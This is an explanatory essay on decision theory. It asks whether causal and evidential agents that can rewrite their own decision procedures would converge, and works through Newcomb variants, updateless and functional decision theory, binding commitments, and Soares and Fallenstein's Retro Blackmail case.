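# Would agents with different decision theories rewrite themselves into the same one?

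## Decision theories and what it means to rewrite one

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Most theories in the field hold that an agent should pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. They differ over which probabilities to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probabilities of what an act would cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probabilities of outcomes given that the agent performs the act, which includes what the act indicates about facts it does nothing to cause. The two theories recommend the same act in everyday choices but different acts when, for example, another party has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction. In such cases, an agent that can change how it decides may have a reason to do so.

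Suppose an agent that follows CDT learns today that it will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, and that it can edit its own code tonight. Should it keep CDT? If not, which decision theory should it adopt, and would an agent that started with EDT adopt the same one?

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands before a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. It may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind, and has left the box empty if it expected the agent to take both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lays out the payoffs:

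| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A single formula for expected utility serves both theories, as Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, explains, with a gap in it for the kind of probability. Let K stand for a state of the world that the agent's act cannot influence, and U(a, K) for the utility of doing act a in that state. Summing over all such states gives:

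- Evidential expected utility of a = Σ P(K | a) × U(a, K)
- Causal expected utility of a = Σ P(K) × U(a, K)

The evidential formula uses the probability of each state conditional on the act, so it treats the act as evidence about the state. The causal formula uses the unconditional probability of each state, because the act cannot change the state. Newcomb's problem has two relevant states, a full opaque box and an empty one.

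In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) work through the case with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, counting a dollar as one unit of utility. For an evidential agent, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

Let p be the probability a causal agent assigns to the box already being full. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which equals p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so under CDT the agent takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so the causal agent usually gets $1,000.

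The calculation changes if the agent can edit its code the night before and the predictor will read the edited code in the morning. CDT now evaluates the edit itself, which causally affects the contents of the box. If the agent writes in a rule to take one box, the predictor will fill the box 99% of the time, so the causal formula values the edit at $990,000. It values leaving the code alone at $11,000, so CDT favours the edit by $979,000. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) make the general point that an agent about to enter a situation in which CDT does badly will find that CDT itself prescribes giving up CDT. This depends on the timing, because if the predictor had read the code last week, the edit could no longer affect the box, and the causal formula would count it as a loss of $1,000.

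### Policies and updateless choice

An evidential agent doesn't need to rewrite itself for Newcomb's problem, since it already takes one box. Its difficulties begin when it learns something before it chooses. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) restates it with small stakes. A perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives the agent $100 if so and nothing if not. The agent knows all of this, and the coin has come up heads.

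Paying after heads costs $10 and gains the agent nothing. CDT and EDT both refuse, because an agent that has seen heads no longer gives weight to what would have happened on tails. Before the toss, the same agent would have valued being disposed to pay at 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, and being disposed to refuse at zero. A causal or evidential agent that could bind itself before the toss would therefore commit to paying.

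Before the toss, the agent evaluates a policy, meaning a function from each possible observation to an action. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai first set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), always evaluates choices from that earlier standpoint. A UDT agent judges by its prior, the probabilities it held before observing anything, and does not update them on what it observes. It pays the $10 when it sees heads.

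Two versions of the theory are in circulation. Write π* for the agent's own policy, o for its observation, and E for an expectation taken by the prior. Then:

- UDT 1.0 picks the action a that maximises E(utility | π*(o) = a)
- UDT 1.1 picks the whole policy π that maximises E(utility | π* = π)

UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately, which can go wrong when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that must press a red or green button, forgets its choice, and then learns that it is on its second try and must press again. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, pressing red has the higher expected payoff, so it may end up with only $5. UDT 1.1 compares complete policies and presses green both times.

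In the transparent variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses this variant as a test case. The predictor has supplied the million only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. CDT and EDT now agree on taking both boxes, because the agent can already see the contents and its choice gives no further evidence about them. With a 99% accurate predictor, they can expect $11,000, as before. An agent that had committed in advance to leaving the $1,000 behind whenever the million is present could expect $990,010. The last $10 comes from the 1% of cases in which the predictor errs and the agent, finding no million, takes the $1,000.

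### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent regards its decision as the output of a mathematical function, and chooses as if it were setting that output wherever anyone runs or predicts the function. Their opening example is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and a perfect psychological twin in another room. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. A causal agent defects because its choice has no effect on the twin, and both end up with $1,000. An FDT agent reasons that the twin is running the same procedure and will reach the same conclusion, so it cooperates. Nobody has a general method for finding out which facts depend in this logical way on a decision, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this is perhaps the theory's biggest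 open problem.

MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as CDT with two changes. FDT chooses policies without conditioning on what the agent has observed, and it counts logical dependence as a form of causation. By treating these changes separately, they can also define updateless versions of CDT and EDT.

| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
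| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

An agent that follows updateless causal decision theory takes one box in Newcomb's problem because, in the causal graph, the prediction depends on the agent's policy. It still defects against its twin in the prisoner's dilemma, because it does not cause the twin's policy. A causal agent and an evidential agent could therefore both give up updating and still disagree about what to do, which is one reason to doubt that rewriting must lead them to the same decision theory.

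### Commitments and successors

A commitment is an act that irrevocably fixes one's later choices. Meacham, who uses the word "binding", separates two things it might mean. It could be willpower, the capacity to make a plan and stick to it, or it could be an extra option, an act that leads straight to the outcome the plan would have reached. Only the extra option helps here. A causal agent that merely intends to take one box tomorrow will then find that two boxes look better by $1,000, and it will take both as long as it follows CDT. Editing its code removes that later choice. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines people who get the same effect without software because they have evolved the ability to make resolutions they cannot reconsider.

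A causal agent would accept only some binding commitments. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Newcomb's problem with a case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. EDT, in its simplest form, advises against smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion. A causal agent would bind itself to take one box in Newcomb's problem, provided that the predictor had not yet made its prediction, but it would refuse to bind itself not to smoke, because the promise would have no effect on the lesion.

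An agent's successor is the agent it would build or turn itself into. Decision theorists write "son of X" for the successor of an agent that follows theory X, and the best-known case is son of CDT. Arbital's entry *Son of CDT* describes a causal agent writing the code for a new agent that it expects to face Newcomb's problem, which is in all relevant respects the same task as editing itself. To find out what son of CDT does in a new problem, one has to work out what code a causal agent would have wanted to write, given what it knew and expected at the time. A narrow patch ("take one box tomorrow") would be enough for the agent we began with, but an agent unsure of what it will face has more reason to replace its whole decision procedure.

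Some decision procedures may have no reason to rewrite themselves. A fixed point is a decision procedure that does not strictly prefer to replace itself, though an agent at a fixed point may be indifferent between keeping its code and swapping it for something that behaves identically. Demski and colleagues say that an agent's properties "tile" when the agent, at earlier stages, does not want to change them in its later stages. They have proved tiling results for UDT under assumptions about what the world rewards.

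### Rules that recommend themselves

The idea that a decision theory can be used to evaluate itself goes back to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who observed in 1982 that choosing a method for a series of decision problems is itself a decision problem. A rule can therefore be used to decide which rule to follow, and it may or may not select itself. Skyrms added that the answer depends on the series of problems.

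Meacham defines a comprehensive strategy as a function that assigns an available act to every decision problem, and a perspective as an agent's probabilities and utilities. A rule is self-recommending from a given perspective if the strategies its followers would actually carry out are among those the rule ranks best from that perspective.

Meacham sets aside some cases in which an agent would prefer not to follow its decision theory for reasons unrelated to the theory itself. For example, an agent that knows a coin landed heads, and knows it will forget this before it can bet, would rather always bet on heads than follow its theory. Similar problems arise if an agent expects its values to change or expects to depart from the theory under temptation. He therefore considers only agents that expect to update their beliefs in the standard way, keep their utilities and stick to the theory.

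Even so, both theories fail. EDT fails in a transparent Newcomb problem, where by its own standard a policy of always taking one box would earn far more than acting as an evidential agent does. For CDT, Meacham borrows a case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time at ever shorter intervals. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so a causal agent takes every one and ends up at −9. Taking the first hundred pieces and then stopping would have left her with almost the full unit.

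If these agents can bind themselves, the verdict changes. Eve binds herself to stop after some finite number of pieces, the evidential agent binds itself to one box before it looks, and each theory now recommends what its followers do. Meacham takes this to show that much depends on whether we should excuse a theory for failures that arise only when agents cannot bind themselves, and he argues that we should not. Binding also doesn't help a causal agent in every case. If the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, the agent cannot influence the prediction, so it takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000.

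### Stable, attractive or correct

Any claim about what an agent would rewrite itself into assumes something about what its environment rewards. Decision theorists call a problem fair, roughly, if its payoffs depend on what an agent does or would do and not on how it reaches its decisions. According to Demski and colleagues, it is fair to penalise agents for walking east, since any agent can walk another way, but unfair to penalise them for being written in C++ instead of Python. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor that rewards only agents that follow it. They consider that problem unfair and Newcomb's problem fair, though critics dispute which problems count as fair.

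A theory is stable if agents that follow it don't want to replace it. Even a useless theory can be stable. A machine that ranks every edit to its code below doing nothing, for example, will never rewrite itself, however badly it performs. A stable theory also may not attract agents that start from other theories, since two theories could each be stable and keep all their own followers. And agents might adopt a theory that no one believes is correct. In the alphabetical case, CDT and EDT agents would both choose to become alphabetical if the rewards were large enough and the predictor had not yet acted.

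According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists may grant that a rational agent would prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, and still maintain that taking one box is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. They expect a correct theory to endorse its own use, and think it damning that CDT advises agents to drop it at the first opportunity. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), replies that rational agents can do worse than irrational ones when someone has arranged the options against them, and that measuring rationality by how well the agent fares assumes the point at issue. The causal theorists seem right on the narrow point that a procedure is not correct just because an agent would rewrite itself into it, as the alphabetical predictor shows. One can exclude that predictor as unfair, but then the notion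 of fairness, rather than self-modification, helps determine which procedure is correct.

An agent can change its decision theory in two ways. In instrumental self-modification, it replaces its decision procedure because the current one ranks the replacement highest. In philosophical revision, it changes its theory because an argument has convinced it that the old one was mistaken. An alphabetical predictor could prompt instrumental self-modification, but it gives the agent no reason to think its theory is mistaken.

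There are four views on whether agents with different decision theories would converge. The first is that agents that commit themselves early enough end up much the same, whatever theory they started with. Yudkowsky gave an early version of this view, arguing that causal and evidential agents would both choose to imitate an agent using "timeless" decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, on a large class of problems. The second, held by Soares and Fallenstein, is that a causal agent's successor is still shaped by its original theory and continues to treat predictions made from its older code as beyond its control. The third is that the result depends on which problems an agent expects to face, so a starting theory has no single successor. The fourth is that agents converge through philosophical revision, because they come to accept the same arguments, whatever rewrite their old theories would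 have recommended.

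## The view that early commitment brings the theories together

Causal and evidential agents disagree about which act to choose once they face a problem. They may still agree about which policy to adopt if they can adopt it before anyone has predicted their choices and before they have learned anything that would change their minds. On this view, both kinds of agent would bind themselves to the same policy, and their behaviour afterwards would not show which theory each had started with.

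The main support comes from Newcomb's problem, its transparent variant and a series of bets on baseball. Early commitment changes what the causal agent does in Newcomb's problem, what the evidential agent does in the baseball bets, and what both do in the transparent variant.

### Newcomb's problem with a contract

An agent that edits its own code the night before pays nothing for the change. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a case where commitment costs money. The agent may pay $300,000 to sign a contract under which it will owe $2,000 if it takes both boxes. After signing, an agent that takes both boxes gains an extra $1,000 but owes $2,000, so a causal agent now prefers one box by $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds.

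The causal agent signs if the predictor has not yet made its prediction, and refuses otherwise. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, it expects $990,000 − $300,000 = $690,000 if it signs and $11,000 if it doesn't, so it would pay up to $979,000 to sign. The evidential agent never signs, because it would take one box anyway. If the offer comes before the prediction, both agents therefore take one box, but the causal agent ends up $300,000 poorer unless commitment is free.

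Even firm two-boxers accept that an agent should commit to one box if it can do so before the prediction. Wolfgang Schwarz, who thinks that no agent can rationally decide to take one box, calls this uncontroversial in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. He sees no conflict, because in his view a bound agent makes no decision when it reaches the boxes and just carries out a plan, like an automaton.

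Some causal agents might take one box without any commitment. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider an agent that suspects it may be a simulation run by the predictor. If it is the simulation, its choice determines whether the predictor fills the real box. By the causal formula, an agent that thinks there is a one-half probability that it is the simulation expects to get 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more from taking one box than from taking both. They prove that, given suitable beliefs of this kind, the policy that looks best in advance is always among those a causal agent could settle on, as long as the predictions vary smoothly with the agent's policy. It may not be the only such policy, and the result fails in some problems where the predictions change abruptly.

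### Transparent boxes

Allan Gibbard and William Harper used transparent boxes to answer a familiar objection to causal decision theory, that its followers end up poorer than evidential agents in Newcomb's problem. When the agent can see what is in the boxes, evidential agents end up poor too.

An evidential agent can foresee its own change of mind. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2008) gives an example with $10 in place of the million, $1 in place of the thousand, and a predictor that is right 90% of the time. Before his agent, Mary, sees the contents, she values taking one box at 0.9 × $10 = $9 and taking both at 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2. If she then sees the $10, one box is worth $10 to her and both are worth $11. If she sees an empty box, the values are $0 and $1. Either way, she will prefer both boxes by $1, and she can work this out before she looks.

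Arntzenius counts this against EDT. He holds that agents should not be able to predict that new evidence, by itself, will raise or lower the value they place on an act. CDT meets this requirement in Newcomb's problem because it weights outcomes by the unconditional probability that the box is full, and an agent's current estimate of that probability should already equal the average of the estimates it expects to have later. But an agent that foresees such a reversal has a reason to prevent it. If it cannot commit in advance, it may refuse the information. When Everitt and colleagues let their agents look into the opaque box before choosing, the evidential agents declined, even though looking carried no penalty, and the causal agent was indifferent.

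An agent that can commit in advance has four policies to compare in the transparent Newcomb problem, because it can choose to take one box or both if it sees the million, and one box or both if it sees that the million is missing. Suppose again that the predictor is right 99% of the time and puts the million in the box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million.

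| On seeing the million | On seeing no million | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| one box | both boxes | $990,010 |
| one box | one box | $990,000 |
| both boxes | both boxes | $11,000 |
| both boxes | one box | $10,010 |

Before the prediction, causal and evidential agents both calculate these figures and choose the policy in the top row. Neither would follow that policy if it were still free to choose when it saw the million.

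The two agents face different deadlines, however. A causal agent has to bind itself before the predictor acts, because afterwards the commitment would only cost it $1,000. An evidential agent can wait until just before it sees whether the million is there, because until then it still regards its own commitment as good evidence that it is. Commitment is therefore early enough to make the agents agree only if it comes before both events.

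### The Yankees and the Red Sox

In the baseball case, also from *No Regrets*, CDT does better than EDT. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 if they win and loses $2 if they don't. A bet on the Red Sox gains $2 if they win and loses $1 if they don't. Just before each bet, a perfect predictor announces whether the agent will win that bet. Arntzenius leaves the length of the series open, and Meacham sets it at ten games.

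If the evidential agent hears that it will win its bet, it backs the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 and a winning bet on the Yankees pays only $1. If it hears that it will lose, it still backs the Red Sox, because a losing bet on them costs $1 and a losing bet on the Yankees costs $2. It therefore backs the Red Sox every time, at an expected value of 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70 a game, and expects to lose $7 over the series.

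The causal agent ignores the announcements, since its bet doesn't affect the game. It backs the Yankees, expecting to gain 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game, or $7 in total. Arntzenius has to assume that the causal agent has no opinion about which bet it will place. If it knew it would back the Yankees and then heard that it would lose, it could infer that the Red Sox were about to win, and it would switch.

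The result changes if the evidential agent can bind itself before the first announcement. An agent that switched sides in response to the announcements would leave the predictor with nothing true to announce in some games, and Meacham excludes such agents. The remaining policies are always backing the Yankees, which is worth $7, and always backing the Red Sox, which is worth −$7. The evidential agent therefore binds itself to backing the Yankees and does as well as the causal agent.

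| | CDT, unbound | EDT, unbound | Either theory, bound early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | both boxes, $11,000 | one box, $990,000 | one box, $990,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb | both boxes, $11,000 | both boxes, $11,000 | one box on seeing the million, $990,010 |
| Ten games | Yankees, +$7 | Red Sox, −$7 | Yankees, +$7 |

### Why the two calculations agree

The agreement has a general explanation. Let π be the policy an agent binds itself to, u its utility, and s a state of the world that the commitment cannot influence. The state has to include anything that affects both the agent's choice of policy and its payoff. With a policy in place of the act, the two formulas for expected utility become:

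- Evidential value of π: E[u | π] = Σ P(s | π) × E[u | s, π]
- Causal value of π: E[u | do(π)] = Σ P(s) × E[u | s, π]

The notation do(π) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It describes an intervention that sets the policy from outside and cuts its links to its own causes, so that the policy no longer carries any information about them. Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

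E[u | π] − E[u | do(π)] = Σ [P(s | π) − P(s)] × E[u | s, π]

If the agent learns nothing about the state from choosing a policy, then P(s | π) = P(s) and every term on the right is zero. The evidential and causal values of each policy are then equal, so the two agents rank the policies the same way.

In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the prediction is part of s, because the predictor has already made it when the agent chooses. The bracket is not zero, since taking one box is evidence that the box is full. This evidence shifts the comparison by $980,000, so taking one box is $1,000 worse for a causal agent but $979,000 better for an evidential agent. If the agent commits before the predictor reads its code, the prediction becomes an effect of π. It then moves from s to the last factor, E[u | s, π], which is the same in both formulas. In the baseball case, s is the winner of each game, and the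 Yankees have a 90% chance of winning under either policy.

The intervention has to apply to the agent's choice of code. In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013), Pearl evaluates a policy by working out the effect of the act it selects for each observation, then averaging over how often each observation occurs. This method treats those frequencies as fixed. In the transparent problem, a predictor reads the policy to decide what the agent will see, so the policy changes how often the agent sees the million.

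Cooper and colleagues state the same equivalence. They say the evidential value of a policy, judged in advance, equals its causal value judged from a standpoint at which all dependence on the policy is causal. If a predictor works from an agent's genes, that standpoint would have to come before the agent's birth.

### What the agreement requires

The main condition is that the policy is correlated with the payoff only through the policy's effects. This condition fails if a predictor has already examined the agent. It also fails in the twin prisoner's dilemma when both twins choose their policies by the same reasoning, since each twin's choice is evidence about the other's without causing it. It can also fail when a third factor influences the choice. If the lesion in the smoking case also made people more likely to bind themselves to smoking, an evidential agent, unlike a causal agent, would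 take its commitment as bad news about its health.

Despite a small violation, the agents will still choose the same policy if the gap between the two values is the same for every policy, or too small to change which policy ranks first.

The agents also need the same prior and utilities. The prior includes beliefs about how predictors respond to different policies, so two CDT agents that disagree about whether anyone will read their code may commit to different policies. An evidential agent must also assign a nonzero probability to choosing each available policy, because it cannot condition on a choice it considers impossible. Everitt and colleagues build this requirement into their agents' models of the world.

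Both agents must choose from the same policies at the same time, and the commitment has to hold. Even a tiny chance of lapsing at each step can defeat it. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) return to Eve and the infinitely divided apple, and suppose that after she resolves to stop, she has an independent 0.0000001 chance of accepting each further piece. She is then certain to accept infinitely many pieces, and so she loses Eden.

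Eve's case also shows that agents may agree without choosing the same policy. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that infinitely many advisers decide for her, one for each piece, in separate cubicles. A causal adviser recommends taking its piece. An evidential adviser that thinks the others reason as it does may recommend refusing, because its own refusal is evidence that they will refuse too. This disagreement disappears if Eve decides alone and can bind herself, because under either theory she then binds herself to a finite number of pieces. But no number is best, since one more piece is always better. A causal Eve might stop after a hundred pieces and an evidential Eve after a million, but their theories wouldn't explain the difference. When several policies tie for best, the agents likewise agree only on which policies are acceptable.

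### One commitment for every problem

On discussion forums, people often claim that CDT and EDT both converge on something like UDT if their followers can commit as early as they like. The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* develops this into a single "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. An agent that makes this commitment doesn't have to foresee each problem and bind itself separately.

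In one of its examples, a near-perfect predictor blackmails an agent by threatening to reveal an embarrassing secret unless the agent pays $100. The predictor loses something by making the threat, and would not have made it if it had expected a refusal. Once the threat has arrived, a causal or evidential agent that cares only about the outcome pays. Before the threat, either agent would commit to refusing, which would leave the predictor no reason to make it. The post argues that an agent that makes the great commitment will behave as an FDT agent does from then on.

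The derivation supports part of this claim. When the evidential and causal values coincide, both agents choose the policy with the highest E[u | π], as UDT 1.1 would if its prior were the beliefs they held when they committed themselves. The derivation does not show that they become FDT agents in every case, because a causal agent still assigns no value to its non-causal influence on a twin. The post's notes come close to this point, since they treat the choice between causal and evidential reasoning as a separate question that the great commitment leaves open.

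The commitment can also be very unattractive when it has to be honoured. The post adapts a case from the philosopher Will MacAskill in which an agent sees a live bomb in the left-hand box and a harmless glitter bomb in the right-hand one. A long-dead predictor, with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, put the live bomb there only if it expected the agent to go right on seeing it. Once they see the bomb, causal and evidential agents both go right and spend a few hours cleaning up glitter. Before the prediction, both would commit to going left, as long as they would accept a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death to avoid the cleaning. If the predictor errs, an agent that has made this commitment sees the bomb, takes the left-hand box anyway and burns to death.

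### Meacham's objection

Arntzenius and colleagues argue that rational agents should welcome the ability to bind themselves, and that an agent that does badly because it lacks this ability has not been irrational. Meacham derives from this what he calls the Binding Principle, which is that a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents that cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues confirmed to him that this was their position.

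Under this principle, EDT's losses with transparent boxes and from betting on the Red Sox would no longer count against it. CDT would also be excused in the case of a man halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, who knows that Death is waiting in whichever city Death predicted he would go to. As he walks towards one city, he grows more confident that Death is there, so he turns back, and he wanders in the desert for four extra hours before he runs out of time and has to choose. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and go. But CDT's losses would still count against it in Newcomb problems where the prediction came before any chance to commit. The principle therefore helps EDT more than CDT, which is awkward for Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal theorists.

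Meacham rejects the principle because adding commitments to an agent's options produces a different decision problem. He compares it to giving the man in the desert a randomising device that Death cannot predict. The man would then have a 50% chance of survival instead of almost none, but this would not show that his theory recommended the right choice when he had no device. Meacham does accept a weaker principle, that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. That principle doesn't apply here, since some rules, including his own "cohesive decision theory", avoid these losses without binding. Schwarz is more sympathetic to the idea that ideally rational agents need the ability to bind themselves, and he has defended the parallel claim about randomising.

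Meacham seems right that an agent's success after binding itself does not vindicate the theory it used when it could not bind itself. But that point concerns how to judge decision theories, while the convergence claim is about what agents would do if they could commit early. An agent that can rewrite its code can commit early, so it actually faces the enlarged problem, and the derivation applies whenever its conditions hold.

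The objection does show how much the claim depends on which commitments are available. Meacham's binding agents can commit to any strategy at no cost. With a more limited choice, causal and evidential agents may still act differently. If the contract in Newcomb's problem cost $985,000, for example, the causal agent would refuse to sign and would take both boxes, while the evidential agent would still take one.

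Agents that commit to the same policy may also go on accepting different theories. The causal agent that signs the $300,000 contract still reasons causally when it reaches the boxes, and takes one box only to avoid the penalty. An agent that rewrites its code might keep only a list of responses and no decision theory.

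## The view that a causal agent's successor keeps the mark of its origin

Causal and evidential agents choose the same policy if they can commit to it before anyone has examined them. But an agent must exist before it can rewrite itself, and by then someone may already have read or copied its code. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a causal agent's successor does well in problems that begin after the rewrite but continues to do badly in those that began earlier.

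Soares and Fallenstein came to the question through the design of AI systems. They think programmers would fail if they started an intelligent system with CDT and left it to find something better. The system would have reasons to improve how it makes decisions, but it would judge every possible improvement by CDT.

### An agent about to be copied

The paper's first example is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its own copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. A CDT agent treats p as fixed, so it defects whatever p is, and two such copies get 1 each.

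The agent also has chances to edit itself:

- At t=1, the agent may rewrite its code.
- At t=2, someone copies the agent.
- At t=3, the agent and the copy may each rewrite their own code.
- At t=4, they play the prisoner's dilemma.

At t=1 there is no copy yet, and any copy will inherit the code the agent has when the copy is made. A rewrite that makes the agent cooperate therefore causes both players to cooperate, which is worth 2. Keeping CDT leads both to defect, which is worth 1, so CDT recommends the rewrite. This assumes the new code treats both players alike. If it could distinguish the original from the copy, a selfish agent would get 3 by making only the copy cooperate.

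Suppose the agent misses this chance and considers the same edit at t=3, when it can change only its own code. If q is the probability that the copy will cooperate, the edit is worth 2q and keeping CDT is worth 2q + 1, so the agent declines. The copy makes the same calculation and also declines, so each gets 1.

In the calculation at t=3, the agent evaluates its own edit as though the copy might choose differently, even though the copy is certain to make the same choice. The calculation would be right for an outsider who could edit only one of the players. Soares and Fallenstein note that such an outsider should make that player defect.

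The edit at t=1 also has to account for the agent's chance to edit itself again at t=3. If the agent only scheduled itself to cooperate at t=4 and kept using CDT to judge later edits, it would cancel the schedule at t=3 for an apparent gain of 1. It therefore has to replace the rule it will use to judge future rewrites as well as the rule it will use to play.

### A standard fixed at the time of the rewrite

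The agent has the same preferences at t=1 and t=3 and applies CDT correctly both times. It reaches different answers because CDT evaluates an alternative act by changing the act and its effects while holding everything else fixed. The copy's code is one of those effects at t=1, but by t=3 it is held fixed.

Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its way of constructing such counterfactuals. A causal agent's optimization target drifts over time because the agent always constructs counterfactuals from the current moment, which keeps changing. At any given time, CDT recommends preventing further drift.

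This gives their main result. At time t, CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself so that, from then on, it does whatever would have been best according to a causal counterfactual constructed at t. Write E with a subscript for an expectation based on the agent's beliefs at that time, with do(…) again marking an intervention. Then the difference is roughly:

- An agent that still follows CDT at a later time s picks the act a that maximises E_s[utility | do(act at s = a)].
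- A successor created at t follows the policy π that maximises E_t[utility | do(code at t = π)].

The second rule resembles UDT 1.1 because it selects a whole policy and doesn't revise it after later observations. However, the successor counts only the consequences that its code at t causes. Soares and Fallenstein point out that even an updateless version of CDT would still treat a prediction made from its earlier code as something it could not influence.

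Drift can be expensive for an agent that keeps CDT. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes a causal agent that knows at 7am that a predictor will visit at 7:30. The agent pays an assistant $100 to threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. If it unexpectedly gets the chance at 8am, it pays another $100 to send the assistant away. It would do this even if it believed that the predictor had foreseen the dismissal and left the opaque box empty. A successor created at 7am would take one box without needing an assistant.

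### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent that can fix its standard at 7am still has reason to care about predictions made before then, because anyone with its original source code could exploit its disregard for them. They construct a blackmail case to show how.

In the first version, the agent can commit early. An AI system has grown rich by trading on the stock market. An honest researcher, who can perfectly predict any system whose source code is available, has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus does nothing for a day, and the agent can prevent the crash only by paying $100 million. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only when confident that the agent will pay.

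As with the blackmailer who threatened to reveal a secret, a causal agent pays once the threat has arrived. In this case, it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. If it can rewrite itself before the researcher obtains its code, CDT recommends that it make itself refuse all such demands. The researcher then reads the rewritten code and does not release the virus.

In Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code when the agent gets the chance to install the patch. The researcher knows about this chance and has not yet decided whether to release the virus. The researcher therefore predicts both whether an agent with that code would patch itself and whether it would pay afterwards. An agent that would install the patch would be safe, because the researcher could tell from the old code that it was going to do so.

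The causal agent sees the matter differently. Let q be the probability that the researcher, working from the old code, decides to release the virus. Installing the patch now does nothing to change q. The causal formula gives:

- Value of installing the patch: −$150 million × q
- Value of declining it: −$100 million × q

The patch looks worse by $50 million × q, so the agent declines it. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus, and the agent pays $100 million.

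The agent might even pay to stay unprotected. If it is certain that the virus is coming, then q = 1 and it expects the patch to cost $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would then give up $49 million to prevent anyone from installing the patch. It would lose $149 million in total and regard this as a saving of $1 million.

The agent would decline the patch even before the researcher had obtained any code, if it expected the researcher to use the original version. The researcher will examine the behaviour of a separate instance that starts from that version, and the agent's edit has no effect on this instance. Soares and Fallenstein want an agent to reason that the instance will consider the same patch, for the same reasons, and reach the same conclusion. CDT does not recommend changing to a procedure that reasons this way about its own past copies, though an evidential agent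 could still treat accepting the patch as good news about the prediction.

The result also doesn't depend on perfect prediction. Suppose the researcher is right 90% of the time about both kinds of agent, and releases the virus whenever they predict that the agent will pay. Agents that accept the patch lose 0.1 × $150 million = $15 million on average, while agents that decline it lose 0.9 × $100 million = $90 million. Accepting is the better disposition whenever the researcher's accuracy is above 60%. The causal agent declines at any accuracy, because it expects the patch to cost it $50 million × q.

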